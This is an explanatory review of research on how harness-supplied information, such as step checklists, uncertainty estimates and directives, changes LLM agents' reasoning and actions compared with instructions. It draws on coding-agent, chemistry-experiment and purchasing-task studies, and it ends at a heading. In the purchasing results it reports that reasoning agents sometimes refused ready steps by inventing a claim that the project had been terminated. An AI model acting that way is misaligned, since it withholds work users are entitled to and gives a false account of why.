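# How the information an agent's harness supplies shapes the reasoning and behaviour of LLM agents

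## What a harness tells an agent, and how information differs from instructions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM working on a task that needs many steps. It reads, reasons, calls a tool such as a shell command or a web search, reads the result, and repeats. A separate piece of software, the harness, runs this loop. It sends the model its text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and determines when the loop ends. Some authors call the harness a "scaffold". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses the relation as an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

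The model's parameters stay fixed while it works, and it carries no memory from one conversation to the next (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*). Anything it needs to know about the current job therefore has to reach it as text in its input, including which files exist, which steps are finished, and how much money or time remains. *HARBOR* (2026), which describes a harness for robot learning, treats this as a design rule and calls information the agent cannot see "effectively unavailable".

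That text includes both instructions and information about the current situation. The claim at issue is that the information changes an agent's reasoning and actions more than the instructions do.

### One coding task, two model calls

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows it through a small request: add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. By the time the model gets its first call, the harness has put a good deal of text around that request. The model receives, in this order:

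- a system message from OpenAI's server
- definitions of the tools, among them a shell tool that "runs a shell command and returns its output"
- general working instructions written for the particular model
- a message on permissions, covering which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user before running a command
- any further instructions that the developer or user has saved in configuration files
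- a short note on the environment, giving the current folder (/Users/mbolin/code/codex5) and the type of shell (zsh)
- the user's request.

The model answers with some reasoning and a tool call, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and calls the model a second time. The model now receives everything in the list again, word for word, followed by its own reasoning, the tool call, and the contents of the README. Because the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, the server can reuse earlier computation, which keeps the cost down. The loop continues until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call.

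No instruction changed between the two calls, so whatever makes the agent's next action differ from its last one came in as information or as its own earlier output. This supports the claim only weakly, since nobody expects an agent to edit a file sensibly without having read it. The claim is more interesting when it concerns facts the agent could do without or work out for itself, such as how many steps it has already finished.

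Information in the input can also become outdated. If the current folder changes partway through a conversation, Codex appends a new note and leaves the old one in place, so the input contains both. Every model also has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in.

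This way of building agents is only a few years old. ReAct, a method from 2022, interleaved reasoning, actions and observations in a single running text. In 2024 the designers of SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, redesigned the interface between agent and computer and substantially raised scores without changing the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats this result as the first empirical demonstration that the interface matters.

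### The harness as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give a definition precise enough to work with. They compared five harnesses on medical tasks and needed to say exactly what they were swapping. A harness, for them, is a triple of procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$, which runs a model $m$ on a task $x$. The run starts from an initial state $s_0$, and each round, numbered $t$, has three steps:

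1. $C_h$ turns the current state into the context, which is the text the model receives: $c_t = C_h(s_t)$.
2. The model responds to that text, and its response is the action: $a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$. Here $\pi_m$ is the model's probability distribution over possible responses, and the sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", because the same text can produce different responses on different occasions.
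3. $U_h$ carries out the action in the task's environment, which yields a new state and an observation $o_t$: $(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid x, s_t, a_t)$.

Before each round, $T_h$ checks the state and returns 0 to continue the loop or any other value to end it. In the README task, $a_0$ is the command that prints the file, $o_0$ is the file's contents, and $c_1$ is the longer input to the second call. When the loop ends, a scoring rule $R_x$ gives the whole trajectory $\tau$ a score $Y = R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1.

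This definition is useful because it separates the state $s_t$ from the context $c_t$. The state contains the history, the files, the plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget, but the model receives only $C_h(s_t)$. A harness may, for example, track the remaining budget exactly without including it in the context. Two harnesses can therefore hold the same state and give the model different contexts. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this is enough for the same model on the same task to form different beliefs about its environment.

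Adding a fact to the context and adding an instruction both change $C_h$, which is one reason people confuse the two. Enforcement, where the harness blocks a forbidden action whatever the model decides, belongs to $U_h$ and does not depend on the model reading anything.

### Five kinds of text

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) built a simulated purchasing project for *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that happens to contain an example of nearly every kind of text a harness can supply. A user gives the agent a plan (set up a budget code, sign an agreement, order the equipment), then asks for the steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished ones again. The agent carries out a step by writing a line that books a numbered work order.

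| Kind of text | Example from the purchasing project | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | "Each step is performed ONCE." | A rule for the whole task, whatever has happened so far |
| History | "ref RC-4808/#W1941" (the agent's own earlier booking) | The record of past messages and actions |
| State information | "s2: TODO (waiting on: s4)" | A fact about where the task stands now |
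| Environment feedback | "step sX is BLOCKED; that work was NOT booked" | What became of the agent's last action |
| Directive | "step sX is already DONE. Do not redo it" | A current fact, plus an order that follows from it, for this turn only |

A rough way to tell information from instructions is to ask whether the sentence could be false. "Step s2 is waiting on s4" could be false, so it is information. "Each step is performed ONCE", used as a rule, can only be followed or broken, so it is an instruction. A directive combines the two, with a first half that could be false and a second half that could be disobeyed.

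Real harness text is messier than the table. Codex's permissions message describes the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run) and also says when to ask for approval, so it mixes the two. The README's contents are feedback when they arrive and history one call later. Even a bare number can lean towards an instruction. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, shows the line that some Claude models receive after each tool call: "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". On the test above this is pure state information. But the line comes inside a tag that labels it a system warning, and a warning is a hint that the reader should do something. (Anthropic's newer models no longer receive these automatic lines.)

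### What the claim asks

The claim combines three questions: whether information from the harness changes how the agent reasons, whether it changes what the agent does, and whether it changes either one more than instructions do.

There is a decent argument that information can help an agent in ways that instructions cannot. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, borrow it from the psychology of everyday tools. A shopping list replaces the hard job of recalling what to buy with the easy job of recognising it on the shelf, without enlarging the shopper's memory. Telling the shopper to remember everything leaves the job as hard as before. Guo and colleagues draw a similar line when they write that prompting settles how to ask but cannot supply missing knowledge. The obvious reply is that a fact alone does not determine what anyone should do about it. The status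 "s10: DONE" is no reason to avoid doing s10 again unless there is a rule, written or assumed, that once is enough. On that view, facts guide action only in combination with instructions, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two matters more.

Agents' reasoning and actions need separate measurements because they do not always match. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models choose batches of experiments. They found that 92% of the models' reasoning traces mentioned exploration, meaning choosing an option in order to learn about it, but traces that expressed more intent to explore mostly did not go with more exploratory choices. That link turned positive once the agents had a statistical tool that reported, among other things, how uncertain each prediction was. The tool did not reliably improve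 the final results, so someone who looked only at scores would have concluded that it had almost no effect.

### Why the comparison with instructions is hard

The effects of information and instructions are hard to separate, largely because harnesses tend to supply both together. Wang and colleagues built a small harness whose components they could switch off one at a time, an experiment called an ablation. Turning off planning removes the plan displayed on every turn, the tool for updating it, the instructions about it and the reminders. This is a fair test of planning as a feature, but it cannot show whether an effect came from the displayed plan or the instruction to keep one. Comparisons of whole harnesses combine even more differences, so Wang and colleagues' finding that the harness and its fit with the model account for about a quarter of the variation in scores does not separate the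 effects of information and instructions either.

More fundamentally, a directive can be hard to separate from information because the instruction itself implies a fact. Zhang and colleagues took 248 moments at which a user mentions a finished step again and measured how often one model, Qwen3-235B, wrongly repeated the step. It did so in 21% of sampled replies with nothing added, 10% with a line reporting that the step was done, and 1% with the full directive, which also said not to redo it. They did not test the instruction without the fact, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because "do not redo step s10" already implies that s10 is done. The fact accounts for roughly half of the total drop when it is added first, but there is no way to measure its share when the instruction is added first.

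Information and instructions have no common unit, so an experimenter can't give an agent equal amounts of each. A sentence of one can match a sentence of the other in length, but not in anything else that obviously matters. Position also matters. Zhang and colleagues halved the error rate by attaching a full checklist to the user's message, while the same checklist in the system prompt left it at 21%. An experimenter who put facts in the user's message and rules in the system prompt could easily mistake an effect of position for a difference between information and instructions. Length can also distort the comparison, since accuracy tends to fall as the context grows, according to Anthropic. The checklist raised the average input in the purchasing project from about 3,100 tokens a turn to 4,900. Even a helpful fact can reduce accuracy somewhat by lengthening the context, so a careful ablation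 would replace it with irrelevant text of the same length instead of just deleting it.

### The two-by-two design

The standard way to separate the effects of information and instructions is to test all four combinations: neither, each alone, and both. The model, the tasks and the rest of the harness stay fixed. Suppose the information is a list of finished steps and the instruction is a rule against repeating them. The following task completion percentages are invented and assume 100 runs per combination.

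| | No instruction | Instruction | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| **Information** | 58% | 76% | +18 points |
| **Effect of the information** | +18 points | +30 points | |

The main effect of an ingredient is its average effect across both settings of the other. For the information, that is (18 + 30) / 2 = 24 percentage points, and for the instruction, (6 + 18) / 2 = 12. The claim holds in this made-up case, because the information's main effect is twice the instruction's.

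The interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes when the other is present. It is 30 − 18 = 12 points when calculated from the information's effects and 18 − 6 = 12 from the instruction's, and the two calculations always agree. Information alone adds 18 points and the instruction alone adds 6, which makes 24, but together they add 36. The extra 12 points come from the combination and can't be credited to either one alone. An experimenter who compared only the 40% and 76% conditions would see a large gain but couldn't divide it between the two. Someone who tested the instruction only in a harness without the list would measure an effect of 6 points, a third of its effect with the list.

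A negative interaction means the two ingredients' effects overlap. If either one alone raised completion from 40% to 60%, and both together also gave 60%, the main effects would be 10 points each and the interaction would be −20 points. Either ingredient could replace the other, so ranking them would be pointless.

Estimating an interaction as precisely as the main effects also takes four times as many runs. With 100 independent runs per cell, each main effect in the invented table has a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone, and the interaction has one of about 10. So the 24-point effect of information is well supported, the 12-point effect of the instruction is probably real, and the 12-point interaction could easily be noise. The same four cells can also be used to study reasoning and action if the experimenter records what the traces contain and which actions follow, along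 with the final score.

Zhang and colleagues come close to a real comparison of information with instructions. They gave Qwen3-235B ten-step projects with or without an accurate checklist, and with or without a rule in the brief that each step is performed once. Without the checklist, 27% of projects were error-free when the brief omitted the rule and 38% when it included it. With both the checklist and the rule, 55% were error-free, and removing the rule changed that figure by at most 6 points in either direction. The checklist therefore added 17 points with the rule and between 22 and 34 without it, while the rule added 11 points without the checklist and at most 6 with it. This favours information and suggests that the effects of the checklist and the rule partly overlap. However, the runs without the rule also used an earlier schedule of trick requests, which makes the comparison less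 clear. The rule was also a single sentence given once at the start, whereas the checklist was a complete record that the harness refreshed every turn. Repeating the rule every turn might have closed some of the gap.

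## Uncertainty estimates and the choice of experiments

An uncertainty estimate gives an agent information that it can't easily work out from its own history, whereas a checklist of finished steps only saves it some reading. A model that has read the results of 20 experiments, for example, can't easily tell how wrong it might be about each of a thousand others. Uncertainty estimates are therefore a good way to test whether information can change an agent's behaviour in ways that instructions can't. The most detailed evidence comes from the September 2026 study by Akke and colleagues, in which five models chose experiments from seven chemistry and biology datasets.

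### Bayesian optimization

One of the tasks is to find the conditions that give the highest yield in a chemical reaction. There are 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst and alter how it works), 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the budget covers 50 of them. Bayesian optimization is a standard way to spend such a budget. It repeats three steps:

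1. Fit a statistical model, the surrogate, to the results so far. For each untested combination $x$, the surrogate gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is its uncertainty estimate.
2. Score every combination with a rule known as an acquisition function.
3. Test the combinations with the highest scores and add the results to the data.

The acquisition function settles how much to explore. A common choice is the upper-confidence-bound rule:

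$$\text{score}(x) = \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

Akke and colleagues set $\beta = 4$, so the score is the mean plus two standard deviations. A candidate at 0.80 ± 0.02 scores 0.84 and ranks below one at 0.70 ± 0.10, which scores 0.90. The second candidate has a lower predicted mean, but its true value could still be above 0.80, and testing it improves the surrogate's predictions in a region with little data.

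A greedy rule uses $\mu$ alone and would pick the candidate at 0.80. Thompson sampling draws one random function that is plausible under the surrogate and picks the best candidate under that function, so it sometimes picks uncertain candidates. Directed evolution makes no predictions and changes one component of the best combination found so far. Akke and colleagues used these rules as reference points for describing the language models' behaviour, and they don't claim that any of them is the best possible policy for these tasks.

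### Prompts and configurations

The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Two of the datasets concern chemical reactions and two concern proteins, with about 150,000 variants each. The other three cover short peptides that clump together, molecules for organic solar cells, and metal catalysts. Earlier researchers had measured most of the combinations, so Akke and colleagues could look up each result instead of running the experiment. Each campaign lasted ten rounds, and the model proposed three to ten combinations in each.

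Akke and colleagues wrote every prompt in three modes, which differ in how much the model can draw on prior knowledge:

- **Default** gives the full description of the problem, with real chemical names and properties.
- **Alias** keeps the properties but replaces the names with labels such as "ligand4".
- **Blind** removes the chemistry. Ligands become vehicles and bases become plants, and the model has to find the best mix of, say, a Minivan and a Dogwood for an unknown function.

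They also varied what they gave the model. The agent's tool fits the surrogate to the results so far and scores all untested combinations by a rule that the model selects. It returns the top-ranked combinations, each with a mean, a variance and a score.

| Configuration | Table of past results in the prompt | Statistical tool |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Yes | No |
| Reasoning | Yes | No |
| Agent | Yes | Yes, and the model can include or exclude particular options |
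| Agent without history | No | Yes, but without the include and exclude filters |

Changing the prompt mode alone changed which ligands GPT-5.4 chose. In one reaction the best ligand is the obscure CgMe-PPh, while the best-known ligand for reactions of this type is X-Phos. GPT-5.4 picked CgMe-PPh in 5.6% of its selections in default mode, 22.3% in alias mode and 48.5% in blind mode. Its selections of X-Phos fell from 63.3% in default mode to 12.3% in blind mode. The directions on how to search were the same in default and alias modes, so most of the first increase in CgMe-PPh selections presumably comes from the names. The names made the choices worse. Qwen3.5 showed a similar pattern, but the other three models did not. Across all the datasets, prior knowledge helped a little on average, by about one batch of experiments, but the uncertainty around that figure includes zero.

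### Measuring beliefs

To find out whether the models were following their data or their memory of the literature, Akke and colleagues also estimated what the models believed. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, read each reasoning trace and estimated how likely the agent thought each option was to be the best of its kind, such as the best ligand. As a check, the researchers derived a second estimate from the options the agent selected. The two estimates correlated at 0.76, which suggests that the reasoning traces are a decent guide to the choices. However, GPT-5-mini could often see the final selection in the trace, which probably accounts for some of the agreement.

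They then asked whether the beliefs changed by a sensible amount as results came in. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expects to think better of a ligand tomorrow, it should think better of it today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and a useful test follows from it. Let $b_i$ be the agent's probability that option $i$ is best, and define two quantities over a series of updates:

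- movement $m$, the sum of the squared changes in all the $b_i$ at every step
- uncertainty reduction $r$, the fall in $1 - \sum_i b_i^2$ from start to finish.

For a rational agent, $m$ and $r$ are equal on average. Suppose an agent assigns 50% to each of two ligands, moves to 90% and 10% after one result, and returns to 50% each after the next. Each step contributes $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, so movement $m$ is 0.64, but the uncertainty reduction $r$ is zero. A single swing like this could be bad luck. If movement exceeds uncertainty reduction across thousands of updates, the agent is reading too much into each result. If movement falls short of uncertainty reduction, the agent is clinging to its earlier view, which is called entrenchment.

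Random errors in the judge's estimates look like changes of belief, so they can be mistaken for overreaction. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and confirmed that a simulated rational agent then scored about zero. All the models still overreacted in every prompt mode, and their beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones.

This finding seems to conflict with a 2025 result by Gupta, Hartford and Liu, who shuffled the outcomes in the history and found that language models did no worse. This could mean that the models were ignoring their feedback. Akke and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the list of tested combinations, which shuffling the outcomes leaves intact, may be steering the search. If so, it would be important to separate the information about what the agent has tried from the information about how well it worked.

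### Measuring exploration

To measure how the models treated uncertainty, Akke and colleagues fitted a single surrogate to every campaign and modelled the probability of each choice as

$$P(x) \propto \exp\big(V\mu(x) + U\sigma(x)\big)$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ converted to standard units. $V$ measures how strongly an agent favours high predicted values and $U$ how strongly it favours uncertainty. A negative $U$ means that it prefers candidates the surrogate is already sure about.

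Three simpler measures were also each compared with a random choice from the untested candidates. Novelty is the share of components that differ between a proposal and the most similar combination already tested. Rarity is higher when a proposal uses options that seldom appear in the history. Coverage gain is the increase in the share of all options tried at least once.

The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, and they acted on it in a narrow sense, since 94% of their exploratory hypotheses involved at least one option that went into the next batch. Yet the reasoning models avoided uncertain candidates more than any of the prediction-based statistical rules did, including the greedy one. Their proposals also stayed closer to past experiments than those of every rule except directed evolution, which by design changes one component at a time. Trying a new ligand in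 an otherwise familiar recipe can be a genuine attempt at exploration and still provide little information.

Akke and colleagues use the term context-stickiness for the models' tendency to cluster their choices around combinations already in the context. They describe it as a gap in competence, since the models express the intention to explore but can't find the regions where an experiment would be informative. Such a gap should close if the harness supplies the missing information, but not if it only adds an instruction to explore.

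### The instruction, the tool and the missing history

Akke and colleagues directly tested the effect of an instruction (supplementary section SI-3.4). In every round, they added two sentences to the prompt. The first was "You have to consider every candidate in the search space." The second told the model to "consider both how candidates can increase fitness" and how they can "reduce uncertainty in the search space for following cycles". Fitness is the quantity to maximise, such as yield. They tested all five models on all seven datasets in default and blind modes, with ten runs per condition, using only the reasoning configuration, without the tool.

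The added instruction produced no significant change in novelty, rarity, coverage gain or performance, but it made the models avoid uncertain candidates slightly less. The 95% confidence interval for the change in $U$ is +0.04 to +0.44 in blind mode and −0.05 to +0.31 in default mode, where it includes zero. The paper's main text omits this small effect and reports only the unchanged exploration metrics.

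The tool and the removal of history had larger effects on the same scale. The table below uses the midpoints of the confidence intervals in blind mode. Its last column converts $U$ into how likely the agent is to choose a candidate compared with another that has the same predicted value but is one standard unit less uncertain.

| Condition, blind mode | $U$ | Relative chance of choosing the more uncertain candidate |
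|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, usual prompt | −2.8 | 6% |
| Reasoning, with the instruction to explore | −2.5 | 8% |
| Agent with the tool and the history | −1.8 | 16% |
| Agent with the tool, without history or filters | −0.9 | 41% |

The comparison is rough because the first two rows pool five models and the last two cover only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, but the differences are large enough to take seriously. Across all the models, the tool moved the agents about halfway from the reasoning models to the uncertainty-seeking statistical rules, and removing the history moved them as far as Thompson sampling.

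When Akke and colleagues removed the history, they also switched off the tool's filters, because the models would otherwise have kept applying the same preferences through them without seeing that they had done so before. A two-by-two experiment separated the effects of the two changes. In blind mode, switching off only the filters raised $U$ by about 0.3, while removing the history raised it by about 0.9 whether the filters were on or off, so the missing history explains most of the change.

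An agent can receive an uncertainty estimate and only partly use it, as Qwen3.5 did in one round of a campaign. The tool recommended combinations with an untested ligand, PPhMe2, whose predicted yield was low but very uncertain. Qwen3.5 correctly identified the uncertainty as a reason to explore, but it already had two PPhMe2 combinations in the batch, so it declined to add a third and filled the remaining places with X-Phos, a "known performer".

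### What the comparison can establish

The tool did more than supply information, so it is harder to conclude that information worked better than an instruction.

The tool ranks the candidates as well as reporting uncertainty, and one of its settings is the upper-confidence-bound rule itself, so a model can explore more just by copying the top of the list. That setting's name, "mean_plus_uncertainty", is also a hint that uncertainty is valuable. A cleaner test would include two conditions that Akke and colleagues did not run, one giving models the means and standard deviations in no particular order and the other giving them the ranked list without any numbers.

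It was unusually hard for the instruction to make a difference. No model can consider each of 150,000 protein variants in a reasoning trace, and the usual prompt already told the models to "maximize discovery potential", so the experiment measured the effect of further encouragement. Akke and colleagues acknowledge that a single wording can't support a strong conclusion.

The study tested the instruction only on models without the tool, which would find it difficult to act on a wish to reduce uncertainty. An agent with the tool could follow the same instruction by changing one setting, so the instruction might have a much larger effect when the information is present.

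The effect of removing the history is hard to interpret for a different reason. An agent that can't see past experiments can't imitate them, so its choices will almost inevitably move away from them. It also can't tell which combinations it has already tested, whereas the tool leaves those out of its list. This makes relying on the tool the safe option, and an agent that does so will resemble a statistical rule. Akke and colleagues reply that removing the history also strengthened the link between the agents' stated intention to explore and what they then did, which suggests that their behaviour changed more than the loss of information required. That is reasonable evidence, but an agent that simply requested a more exploratory ranking whenever it meant to explore would produce the same pattern.

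None of this reliably improved results. No configuration clearly beat the average of the statistical rules, and removing the history made no detectable difference to scores. Removing it may help on datasets that reward a wide search and hurt on those that reward small changes to a good recipe. The correlation was consistent with this (0.6), but with only seven datasets its confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.96.

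The study gives good evidence that changing an agent's information can change its choices, and weaker evidence that information matters more than instructions. The largest shift towards exploration came from taking information away, so a harness designer can't assume that more facts will lead to better behaviour.

### Earlier experiments with bandits

Researchers had already studied a simpler version of this problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, or arms, and sees the reward only for the arm it chose. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a set of buttons to press. In the harder version, one of the five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%.

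They built 32 prompt designs from five yes-or-no choices, including whether to hint at the need to explore, whether to show the raw history or a summary of it, and whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning. In more than 60% of runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button again after some early point. The only configuration that worked well combined GPT-4 with the hint, step-by-step reasoning and a summary that listed how often each button had been pressed and its average reward.

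When Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the summary with the raw history and kept the hint and the reasoning, GPT-4 failed again. This comes close to showing directly that an instruction to explore can be insufficient without the right state information. However, the summary could be calculated from the raw history, so the benefit came from having the harness do the arithmetic. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the hint or the summary mattered more, because GPT-4 was expensive to run and they tried it on only about ten representative designs, mostly with ten runs each.

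Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, went further and put the ingredients of the upper-confidence-bound rule into the prompt. For each arm $a$ at time $t$, the model received the average reward so far and an exploration bonus:

$$\text{bonus}(a,t) = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

$N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has chosen the arm, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. With $\alpha = 0.5$, after 100 rounds, an arm with 4 tries has a bonus of 0.54 and one with 50 tries has a bonus of 0.15. The model performed better with this support than with the raw history. But the prompt also described how bandit algorithms work, and a model that knows the rule only needs to add the two numbers supplied for each arm. The harness therefore largely determined the choice, as it did with the chemistry tool.

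*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) offers more favourable evidence for instructions. When the prompt only implied that models should explore, they often settled on a poor arm early. Models told directly to explore did so more, but GPT-4 still struggled when the arms differed by only 20 percentage points.

This result is compatible with the null result in chemistry because the tasks make different demands. Any model can explore two or three arms by trying the other ones once it has a reason to, but with thousands of combinations it has to know which experiments would be informative. Akke and colleagues similarly say that prompts can help with gaps in strategy but not with gaps in competence. The difficulty with small differences is also consistent with this, since recognising that two averages are too close to tell which option is better requires a sense of how uncertain each one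 is.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) avoids this problem by leaving the reasoning about uncertainty to an ordinary bandit algorithm. The language model uses its knowledge of the subject to suggest a handful of promising candidates from a very large set of possible actions, and the algorithm decides which of them to try. This worked far better than a baseline without a language model.

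### Where uncertainty estimates come from

The chemistry tool could calculate a standard deviation because the candidates formed a fixed list and each experiment returned a number. Most agents have neither a fixed list nor numerical results. A coding agent, for example, has no surrogate model to predict whether its repair will work, so the estimate has to come from the language model. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of producing this estimate.

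| Source of the estimate | How it works | Main drawback for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Low probabilities for the words the model produced indicate uncertainty | Many leading models don't consistently provide them |
| Agreement between samples | The model answers several times, and disagreement indicates uncertainty | Repeating every step of a long task is very expensive |
| Stated confidence | The prompt asks the model for a number | It has little theoretical basis and tends to become inflated as the context grows |

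Uncertainty estimates that take little compute are often poor. Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. The estimates ranked a successful run above a failed one between 47% and 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict better than a baseline that used only the number of the current step. They also found that averages over whole tasks can hide overconfidence that appears only in the later steps.

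*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tests whether it helps to feed such an estimate back to the agent. It compares two harnesses that both asked the agent for its confidence at every step. One discarded the answer, and the other kept it in the history, where the agent could read it later. This comparison isolates the effect of the information unusually well, and keeping the estimates did not help. Across five models and five benchmarks, agents completed 27.8% of tasks with the estimates in their history and 28.6% without them. With roughly 2,500 runs on each side, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. GPT-5.1, the model Matsnev examined most closely, was also much too confident throughout.

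Matsnev's third harness did change behaviour. It required agents to estimate separately how incomplete the user's request was, and to ask for clarification whenever that estimate reached 0.5. The agents became much better at asking when a request really was incomplete, although overall task success fell slightly to 27.0%. Because this harness added both a more specific estimate and a rule for using it, the improvement can't be credited to the information alone.

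The contrast with the chemistry tool makes sense because a surrogate calculates something the model could not easily calculate itself, while an agent's stated confidence repeats information already in the model's earlier output. An estimate can also be useful without being returned to the model, since a harness can pass success probabilities to a separate program that controls spending.

### A short cue of doubt

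In one experiment, an expression of uncertainty helped even though it contained no measurement. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts at maths problems by two small models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. They cut each attempt off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length, inserted a short phrase and let the model continue. A control group continued from the same point without the phrase, to show how many attempts would recover by chance.

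The cue phrases, none of which identified the mistake, led the model to recover in around 15% of the failed attempts. In the control group, recovery fell almost to zero when the attempt was cut 90% of the way through, so the phrases made the most difference late in an attempt, when the model had nearly committed to a wrong answer.

"Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" is a claim about the current attempt and could be false, whereas "Wait, let me double-check" states a plan to check. Kim and colleagues found only small differences between the phrases, so expressing doubt worked about as well as stating a plan, and the model evidently required no instruction on what to do about the doubt.

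However, Kim and colleagues inserted the cue only into attempts they already knew had failed, so it carried the valuable information that doubt was justified. In normal use that information isn't available, and a harness would interrupt correct reasoning as well. When other models raised doubts unprompted, they were on a wrong path only about a quarter of the time. The experiment did not measure how many correct answers an unnecessary cue would spoil.

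These models also solved problems in a single stretch of text, without tools or a harness to report results. Kim and colleagues expect expressions of doubt to matter less for agents, because a tool result that contradicts the model's reasoning can expose a mistake even if the model expresses no doubt.

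## Task progress that is shown, turned into directives, or enforced

When an agent places the same order twice, its history usually contained the information it needed to avoid the mistake. A harness can make that information harder to overlook by displaying the status of every step or by stating what that status means for the current request. It can also block actions that the status rules out. The purchasing experiment by Zhang and colleagues compares these options with the model and the projects held fixed.

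### Step statuses and scoring

Each project lasts 44 turns. A program writes all the user's messages in advance and includes the same difficulties every time: two requests for steps that aren't ready, two mentions of finished steps, one question about a cancelled step, and one real order to redo something. Partway through, the user cancels one step and removes a prerequisite from another. Because the user is scripted and always cooperative, the projects are easy to compare but tidier than real work.

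Every step has one of four statuses:

- **CANCELLED:** the user has cancelled the step.
- **DONE:** a valid booking for the step exists.
- **BLOCKED:** at least one of the step's prerequisites isn't done.
- **TODO:** none of these applies, so the agent may carry out the step on request.

A booking is a line with two codes. One identifies the step and appears only in the brief, the user's opening description of the project. The other is a work order number that changes with every request. A simple program can therefore check which step the agent booked and whether the booking is new.

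The main measure is strict episode success. A project counts as a success only if the agent avoids six errors: repeating a finished step, carrying out a cancelled one, carrying out a blocked one, skipping a requested step that was ready, carrying out a step nobody asked for, and refusing a real order to redo a step.

Strict success magnifies small differences in per-turn accuracy. On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B handled 91.0% of the scored turns correctly with only the transcript and 95.6% with a checklist. Each project has 16 scored turns, so if errors were independent, strict success would be $0.910^{16} \approx 22\%$ and $0.956^{16} \approx 49\%$. The actual rates were higher, at 38% and 55%, because errors tend to cluster in the same projects.

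### The four conditions

| Condition | What the agent receives | Forbidden bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | The brief and the conversation so far | Go through |
| Checklist | The same, plus the status of every step, added to each user message | Go through |
| Directives | The transcript, plus one line on the requested step, such as an order not to redo it because it is done | Go through |
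| Enforcement | The same as with directives, plus a notice after any refusal | The harness refuses them |

The checklist comes straight from the program that generated the project, so it is always right. For the other two stateful conditions, the harness has to keep its own records:

1. At the start, the agent's model converts the brief into a list of steps, prerequisites and codes.
2. On each relevant turn, a separate call to the model, the matcher, works out which step the user means.
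3. The harness looks up that step's status and adds the matching directive.
4. After the agent replies, the harness looks for a valid booking and updates the status.

The table below gives strict success rates in percent. Each figure is based on 128 projects, and mid-range figures are uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The fifteen-step projects also have denser prerequisites.

| Model and project | Transcript only | Checklist | Directives | Enforcement |
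|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 38 | 55 | 84 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 50 | 59 | 87 | 98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | 25 | 32 | 68 | 98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 32 | 36 | 75 | 97 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 80 | 80 | 88 | 95 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 63 | 88 | 95 | 93 |

When models ran without reasoning, directives and enforcement helped every time. The checklist was less reliable. Its advantage over the transcript was statistically significant only for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, and that advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced the purchasing task with a software release (44% with the checklist and 48% without).

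A trivial program that books every request and has no memory scores 100% behind a gate with accurate records. The 98% score under enforcement therefore measures the quality of the harness's records and gives little information about the agent. The evidence on whether information changes behaviour comes from the other three conditions.

Reasoning before each reply narrowed the gaps, mainly by raising the transcript-only score. It did not improve the score under enforcement. Reasoning agents sometimes declined steps that were ready, and in several cases they justified this by inventing a clause about the project having been terminated. A harness that can only refuse actions cannot make an agent take a step it has declined.

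### The trap turn

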